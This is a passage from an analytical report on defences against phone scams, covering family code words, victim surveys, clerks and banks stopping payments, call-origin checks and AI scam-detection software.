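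Stress also narrows the choices people consider. In an experiment by Keinan (1987), students who expected electric shocks chose answers to multiple-choice problems before they had looked at all the options. A parent on the phone with a supposed kidnapper has a similar problem, because the caller offers only one option, paying, and the parent has to think of any others.

Researchers cannot ethically make a parent believe that someone is about to kill their child. Experiments usually create stress by having people give a speech to unfriendly judges, so they probably understate the effect of a kidnapping call on memory. They also ask people to recall something, whereas a parent on the call has to think of the code word without a prompt.

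Surveys of real victims suggest that the bigger obstacle is that they don't suspect a scam. Kitamura (2023), in *なお続くオレオレ詐欺の巧妙さ*, reports a 2018 survey by Japan's National Police Agency of people who had received "it's me" calls, with results for 354 who paid and 428 who saw through the call themselves. Nearly all of them already knew about the trick (96.9% of those who paid and 97.9% of those who didn't), so knowing about it doesn't explain why some people paid.

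The two groups differed more in how safe they had felt. Of the people who paid, 4.8% had thought beforehand that they might become victims, compared with 14.9% of those who saw through the call. Of the victims who had felt safe, 57% said they had trusted themselves to recognise a relative's voice or a lie, and 3.9% said they had already taken precautions. Hindsight may explain some of the gap, since a person who has just lost money may exaggerate how confident they had been.

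*It's Me Again*, an English summary of what appears to be the same survey, reports that about 90% of the victims could not see through the call because the voice was too similar to their son's or grandson's. That was in 2018, when the callers used their own voices. Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher who spoke to Arshad, recommends a code word, but people who trust a familiar voice are less likely to ask for one. LaRubbio and colleagues make the same point about the focus groups, whose members thought highly of code words. A code word helps only once the person has recognised that the call is suspicious.

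Kitamura cites a 2020 survey of 2,083 Japanese adults aged 60 and over, in which nearly 80% of those who had received a scam call in the past year realised what it was during the call. The calls included fake bills and fake tax refunds. Anyone who still believed the caller's story wouldn't have counted the call as a scam. Many of these people could have asked for a code word, but they didn't need to because they had already recognised the scam.

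If a family decides in advance when to ask for the code word, asking can depend less on suspicion. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that such plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people did what they intended. Most of the tests concerned ordinary goals, such as exercise or medical appointments. A family's plan could be "if a relative's trouble is going to cost money, I ask for the word". The Hokkaido police card uses this principle by listing stories that "it's me" callers tell, such as a polyp in the throat, a lost bag, a bad share deal or a pregnant girlfriend, with an instruction to ask for the password on hearing one.

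Practice probably helps too. Farid recommends that couples quiz each other on the word from time to time because they rarely use it. *Retrieval Practice Protects Memory Against Acute Stress* (Smith, Floerke and Thomas, 2016) supports this kind of practice. Its 120 participants learned material either by rereading it or by repeatedly recalling it, and some were put under stress a day later. Stress lowered the scores of those who had reread the material but not of those who had practised recalling it.

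Child-safety research suggests the same, although it has mostly taught children to refuse and run to an adult rather than ask for a password. Poche, Yoder and Miltenberger (1988) sent actors to lure kindergarten and first-grade children. Three-quarters of the untrained children immediately agreed to go. A standard safety talk worked for fewer than half, and a video combined with rehearsal worked best. Some child-safety educators doubt that passwords suit young children, who may forget the word, tell it to their friends or believe an adult who has an excuse for not knowing it. Adults who hear a weeping "daughter" on the phone are also vulnerable to such an excuse.

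### Acting on a wrong answer

A target who asks for the code word and doesn't get it still has to refuse to pay. Doubt often isn't enough to make people refuse. The woman in the Japan Post Bank case questioned her "son" and paid anyway.

Kagoshima Prefecture (鹿児島県) published a police survey of 106 phone-fraud victims. When the caller first made contact, 54 suspected nothing, 21 were somewhat suspicious but interested in what the caller had to say, and 10 thought the story was odd. Victims could give more than one answer, so between about 20% and 29% had doubts at the start and paid anyway. Most victims had fallen for fake bills, and greed or curiosity may explain more of those payments than fear does.

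In a larger survey of 628 people cheated by phone fraudsters in 2021, 79.9% became suspicious only after they lost the money, according to Aichi Prefectural Police (愛知県警察, 2022). These surveys can't show how often suspicion stops people from paying, because they leave out everyone who became suspicious and kept their money.

A missing code word should be harder to explain away than vague unease, because the family has already agreed what it means. But a supposed kidnapper can still offer an excuse, and a parent who badly wants to believe him has no other evidence to check it against. Haywood Talcove of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks, advises in an AARP article that people hang up and call their relative if the caller doesn't give the word. That call gives the target strong evidence when they are most likely to waver.

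It also gets the target talking to someone other than the caller, which few victims do. Police in Nara surveyed 149 victims in 2022, and 93.3% had consulted nobody, according to *特殊詐欺のアンケート結果* (2023). In Kagoshima, a 2026 police report on 81 people caught up in phone, investment and romance scams found that 73% had consulted nobody. Some said the scammer had forbidden it or threatened them with arrest. About half of those who had lost money thought that talking to family or friends would have prevented it.

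These published results don't include the number of victims' families that had a password. The police who run such surveys could also ask whether the family had one and whether anyone asked for it. They would learn more from the answers than from another count of how many victims knew about the trick.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that 30% of families have a code word, that half of the people in those families think to ask for it during a fake call, and that 80% of those who ask stop when the caller fails. The share of all targets whom the word protects is then:

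30% × 50% × 80% = 12%

Only the uptake figure is based on a measurement, the Osaka ceiling of 8.8%. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of targets protected |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 8.8% of families have a word, as in Osaka at most | 3.5% |
| Every family has a word | 40% |
| Everyone with a word asks for it | 24% |
| Everyone who gets a wrong answer stops | 15% |

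On these figures, getting families to choose a code word matters most, because most don't have one. That is encouraging for campaigns like Starling's, since a family can choose one in two minutes.

But the calculation counts everyone who asks for the word as protected by it, including people who wouldn't have paid anyway. In the invented example of 1,000 parents, half doubt the story. Without any checks, 10% of the doubters and 60% of the believers pay, which makes 350 payments. If 80% of the doubters with a code word ask for it, but only 20% of the believers with one do, the average is still half. The word still counts as protecting 120 parents, but 96 of them are doubters, few of whom would have paid, so it prevents only 24 payments, or 7% of the total.

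| Change to the example | Payments prevented, out of 350 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Every family has a word | 80 |
| Every doubter with a word asks | 26 |
| Every believer with a word asks | 82 |
| Everyone who gets a wrong answer stops | 30 |

Getting every family to choose a code word now matters about as much as getting people who believe the call to ask for it. Doing both would prevent 272 of the 350 payments. People who doubt the call hardly affect the result, so a survey that counts how many people would ask a suspicious caller for a code word measures the wrong group.

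The assumption that 20% of believers would ask is also probably generous. DeStefano told senators that people almost never do, and Del Mastro, who followed the caller's instructions for five hours, had no reason to ask. If only 5% of believers ask, the code word prevents 13 of the 350 payments at today's assumed uptake and 44 if every family has one. A rule that made every believer ask would prevent 82, even if only 30% of families had a word.

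## Stopping the payment: clerks, banks, police and phone warnings

A code word or a call to the relative helps only if the target thinks to use it, and targets who believe the caller seldom do. To pay the caller, though, the target must go to a shop or a bank, or approve a transfer, and someone who hasn't heard the scream on the call can then ask about the payment.

The clerk never hears the caller's voice, so the clerk's position is the same whether the caller used a stock recording, an accomplice or a voice clone. The clerk sees a frightened customer, an unfamiliar payee and a phone that the customer won't put down. A clone can matter only by making the parent more willing to lie to the clerk. Young, who drove for 30 hours to raise a ransom, stopped paying when a banker and the police stepped in.

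### What clerks and bank staff have stopped

Japanese police count the payments that other people interrupt. Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (2026), in *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について*, gives provisional figures for the first half of 2026:

| Who stepped in | Cases | Money saved | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 353 | ¥1,140 million | ¥3.2 million |
| Convenience-store clerks | 343 | ¥33 million | ¥97,000 |
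| Friends, acquaintances and other people at the cash machine | 104 | ¥82 million | ¥790,000 |
| Everyone else, including police | 98 | ¥31 million | ¥320,000 |

Fraudsters completed 3,100 cases in the same period, so people stopped more than one in five of the attempts that reached the payment stage. Victims lost ¥34.5 billion in the completed cases, so less than 4% was stopped by value. About 70% of the lost money left by internet banking or cryptocurrency, with no face-to-face contact. Only 13% went through cash machines and bank counters, and another 13% was cash or gold that victims handed over in person.

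The figures cover every kind of fraud in the police's "special fraud" category, including investment and romance scams. The "it's me" type made up 358 of the 3,138 recorded cases and 4% of the losses. The police don't say how many of the 898 interrupted payments were of that type.

Under Britain's Banking Protocol, bank, building society and Post Office staff learn the warning signs of fraud and call the police to the branch. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the scheme stopped £58.8 million in 2025, with 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests. That is about £4,900 per call, and about £1 for every £22 that fraudsters stole that year. The scheme stopped £54.7 million in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. These figures again cover all fraud, and UK Finance, which represents the banks, doesn't report how many customers later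 paid some other way.

Neither set of figures shows how many payments staff would have stopped without training. A trial of BankSafe, AARP's online course for bank and credit union employees, comes closer because it had a control group. AARP says the 2018 pilot involved 1,816 employees at 82 institutions, and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared those who took the course with the control group over six months. Trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, against $70 for the others, according to Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019).

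One customer probably accounts for much of the twelvefold difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that the trained group saved nearly $1 million in total and the untrained group $54,384, and lists among the results one customer who avoided losing $500,000. Without that case, the difference would shrink to between fivefold and sevenfold. Trained employees also reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate of the others, according to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, and this measure depends less on any one case.

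BankSafe covers all financial exploitation of older customers, including theft by relatives and carers. A teller can look into such theft over several visits, but a parent in a fake kidnapping may come in only once, with the caller listening.

### When the caller is listening

Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told the Senate hearing in July 2026 that a customer who suddenly seems frightened, evasive or coached may be showing signs of exploitation, ConsumerAffairs reported. Asking the customer about it is difficult because the caller may be listening on an open line, as Wendy Mueller's was, and a parent who fears that saying the wrong thing will get their daughter killed may tell the clerk the money is for a holiday.

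When the caller is listening on speakerphone, a clerk can write down the question "Is someone on the phone telling you to do this?" and the customer can nod in reply. None of the published trials measured this.

The police can also arrest a criminal who is waiting nearby. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid roofers £16,000 and returned to the bank in April 2025 for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A staff member called the police, who arrested both roofers. A virtual kidnapper is usually in another country, where the officers can't arrest him, but they can find the person he claims to have kidnapped.

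An open phone line during a payment is a warning sign that machines can detect. Since July 2025 some Japanese banks have used cash machines that detect when a customer is on the phone, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *「国民を詐欺から守るための総合対策 2.0」の取組状況* (2026). In Britain, mobile networks send banks real-time signals that can show when a customer is on a call while making a transfer. A virtual kidnapper can avoid both systems by hanging up, but then the parent can phone the daughter. Neither country has published how many payments these systems stopped.

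Callers also split the ransom, as Del Mastro's did. Small sums draw less attention, but each payment puts the target in front of another clerk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk has a 25% chance of stopping a single $8,000 payment, which saves $2,000 on average. If the caller splits it into four payments of $2,000 and each clerk has a 10% chance of stopping the scam for good, there is a 34% chance that one of them will. The average saving is then about $1,800, because some money has usually gone by the time a clerk steps in. If each clerk's chance is 5%, the saving falls to about $950. Splitting therefore helps the caller a lot only if clerks largely ignore small payments, and the Tokyo figures suggest they don't have to. Convenience-store clerks there stopped almost as many payments as bank staff, and the payments the store clerks stopped averaged ¥97,000.

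### Holding the money and giving it back

A person who transfers money from a phone at home doesn't deal with a clerk, so the bank has to notice the fraud itself, and quickly. A Cabinet Secretariat chart on investment and romance fraud describes criminals who move money repeatedly between accounts and convert it to cryptocurrency, so it is already hard to recover by the time the police hear of it.

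Japan has responded by sharing information earlier. By May 2026, 938 financial institutions had joined arrangements for quickly alerting the police to transfers that looked like fraud. In 39 of the 47 prefectures, the police also give banks details of accounts that criminals have used, which helps the banks find other customers who have paid into them. A parent could get a warning this way without having told anyone.

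Britain changed its law in October 2024 so that banks can hold a suspicious domestic transfer for up to 72 hours longer than before. Delays are particularly useful against fake kidnappings because even a short hold would often give the family time to find the relative, and a hold also works when the parent still believes the caller.

Singapore has gone further and, since July 2025, has let police order banks to restrict a person's account for up to 30 days at a time if the person is being scammed and won't believe it. The objection is that the state overrides an adult's decision about their own money, and in a real kidnapping it might block the ransom. That objection is much weaker against a hold of a few hours while police look for the supposed victim than against a month's restriction.

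Refunds come after the loss, but a bank that must pay for a scam has more reason to hold a suspicious transfer or close a criminal's account. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. UK Finance says customers got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered in the first year. It also says that refunds aren't stopping the fraud, though it has an interest in saying so, because it wants technology and telephone companies to help pay.

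The rules cover only bank transfers within the UK. They exclude ransoms wired abroad or paid in cash, so most of the American families in this record would have got nothing under them. US law mainly protects people against transfers they didn't authorise, and a parent who pays a ransom has authorised the payment.

### Checking where a call comes from

Phone companies can also act before the target answers. In the United States, the largest carriers have had to use the STIR/SHAKEN system on their internet-based networks since June 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three grades, and the receiving company checks it. The top grade means the first company knows its customer and that the customer is allowed to use the number shown. The middle grade means it knows only the customer. The lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network, which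 is typical of calls from abroad.

Signing calls should make it harder for scammers to display a relative's number, as callers did to the families of Simone Boustead and Jeremy Vincent. But older parts of the telephone network can't carry the signature, so blocking every unsigned call would also block some real calls from relatives. The signature also verifies only the number, not who is using it, so a scammer who buys an American number in the ordinary way can get the top grade. A valid signature on Del Mastro's call would not have shown her who was calling.

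Blocking foreign calls is cruder and may stop more. Tokyo's police found that 68% of the 7,006 numbers they identified in the first half of 2026 were international. About 480,000 households across Japan switched off international calls on their landlines in 2025. This may partly explain why reports of suspicious calls in Tokyo fell from 29,460 in the first half of 2025 to 16,756 a year later. "It's me" cases fell only from 385 to 358, and total fraud losses rose by 46% because investment scams on social media nearly doubled. The block also stops a daughter overseas from ringing home in a real emergency.

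### Software that listens to the call

A program that follows the conversation could warn the target during the call. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a model can tell that a caller is about to ask for money. The researchers used 5,645 synthetic scam calls in Chinese and labelled each of the scammer's lines with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure or asking for personal information. After each line, a model estimated the chance that the caller would demand money within the next few lines.

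Including the scammer's tactics helped models predict a money demand when a scam built up gradually. In a fake customer-service call, a model given both the words and the tactics put the chance of a money demand at 0.99 two lines before it came, while a model given only the words stayed at 0.02. Kidnapping calls rarely build up this way. They averaged three scammer lines, about half the length of the other calls, and only 6% asked for personal information first.

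In one example, the caller says that a gang abroad is holding the target's son and demands a million yuan. Both models scored this opening line at 0.05 or less, even though it included the ransom demand. When the caller repeated the demand with a threat, the words-only model's score rose to 0.66, but the combined model's rose only to 0.04 because the call had included none of the usual preparation. One line later, when the caller offered the account details, the combined model's score reached 0.93. A warning then would come too late for the researchers' test, but it could still help a parent who had yet to find the money.

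That example isn't typical of the combined model either. It gave an early warning on 24 of the 27 test calls that went straight to a money demand, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini that read only the words did so on 25. The same GPT model warned early on only 7 of the 40 calls in which the scammer asked for information before money. The 27 calls are a small sample, and not all of them were kidnapping scams.

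Every call in the collection was a scam, so Lee and colleagues couldn't measure how often the software would interrupt an honest conversation. If it does so too often, people will switch it off. Suppose, with invented figures, that one call in 1,000 is a scam and the software catches 90% of them. If it also flags 1% of honest calls, only about one warning in 12 is right, and if it flags 10%, about one in 112 is. A detector for ransom demands alone could do much better, because honest callers almost never make them. It would also go off in a real kidnapping, so the message on the screen should be "phone your son" and not "this is a scam".

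Google has offered a feature of this kind, Scam Detection, on its Pixel phones since 2025. An AI model on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of scams and alerts the user during the call. The owner has to switch it on, and Google published no error rate at launch. The feature doesn't run on calls from saved contacts, which protects privacy, but it presumably wouldn't run if a scammer spoofed a relative's saved number either.

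Google has tested a second warning with British banks. It appears when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number, and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google said in December 2025 that the warning had helped thousands of people end such calls, but didn't say how many others had carried on. A virtual kidnapper doesn't need to see the target's screen, so his calls wouldn't trigger the warning.
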